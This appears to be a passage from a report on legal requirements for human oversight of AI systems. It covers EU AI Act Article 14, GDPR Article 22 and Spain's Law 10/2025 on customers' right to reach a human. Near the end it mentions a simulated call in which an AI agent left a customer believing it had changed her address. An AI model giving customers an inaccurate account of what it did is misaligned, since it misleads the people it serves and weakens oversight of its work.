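The current text of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret, override or reverse its output, and stop the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

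Awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest of these protections, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions don't prevent it. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A company could give its guards a clear screen, a stop button and an hour's training and still not know whether they ever reject a false alert. EDPS (2026), a checklist on human intervention, goes further than Article 14 in calling for "fail-safe" oversight where automated decisions put people's rights at high risk.

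For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two to be the system's own operator. The text doesn't require the first person's answer to be hidden from the second, although the experiments suggest that much of the benefit depends on this. National or EU law can also exempt police and border authorities on the grounds that the check is disproportionate, even though a false match can do the most harm when they act on it. The check wouldn't have covered Kenwood's detector, which scanned for guns and did not identify anyone.

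Companies don't have to meet these requirements yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, the rules apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The ban on inferring employees' emotions already applies, but the oversight duties for systems that read customers' emotions do not apply yet.

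An older safeguard, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company may make such decisions only in limited cases, such as with the person's explicit consent, and must usually let them ask for a human to intervene. The rule could cover a bank's voice agent that closes an account by itself, but probably not one that mishears a house number.

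A company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve". *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document, treats a decision as "solely automated" if it involves no meaningful human intervention. By that standard, the reviewer in the last row of the first table, who accepts all 1,009 alerts, provides no meaningful intervention. A company that uses planted cases would have evidence that its reviewers can disagree with the machine. The European Commission had proposed weakening Article 22, but governments removed the proposal from a draft compromise, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

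### The right to reach a person

Spain's Law 10/2025 goes further for customers by barring companies from using automated systems as their only customer service (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025). A caller may ask for a person at any point in the conversation. Companies must answer 95% of these requests within three minutes on average, and may not cut a caller off because the wait is long. A caller who is dissatisfied with the employee can ask for a supervisor.

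The law covers basic services such as electricity, water, transport and telecoms, and large companies in general. It took effect on 28 December 2025, and companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt, according to the law firm Monlex. Banks follow a separate rule that also bans machine-only service, but instead of a three-minute limit it calls for them to answer as soon as their staff and equipment allow.

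The evidence from Alibaba supports giving callers access to a person from the start, before they become frustrated. But a right to ask for a person helps only callers who know they need one. In the simulated call about the jigsaw, Mei Patel thanked the agent and ended the call because she believed it had changed her address. A three-minute limit also encourages companies to answer quickly, even if the employee hasn't had time to read the agent's notes.

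Another part of the Spanish law may help customers like her more. For complaints and some other requests, a customer can ask for a written receipt that records the content, date and time. If she complains by phone and agrees to a recording, the company must make one and tell her how to get it. She could then prove what the agent told her, and the company bears the burden of proving that it complied with the law. Most companies outside finance must also evaluate their service every year, or every two years if they are small, and publish an outside audit of the results. The audits must check how quickly callers reached a person, but they don't have to check how often the agent saved the wrong address.
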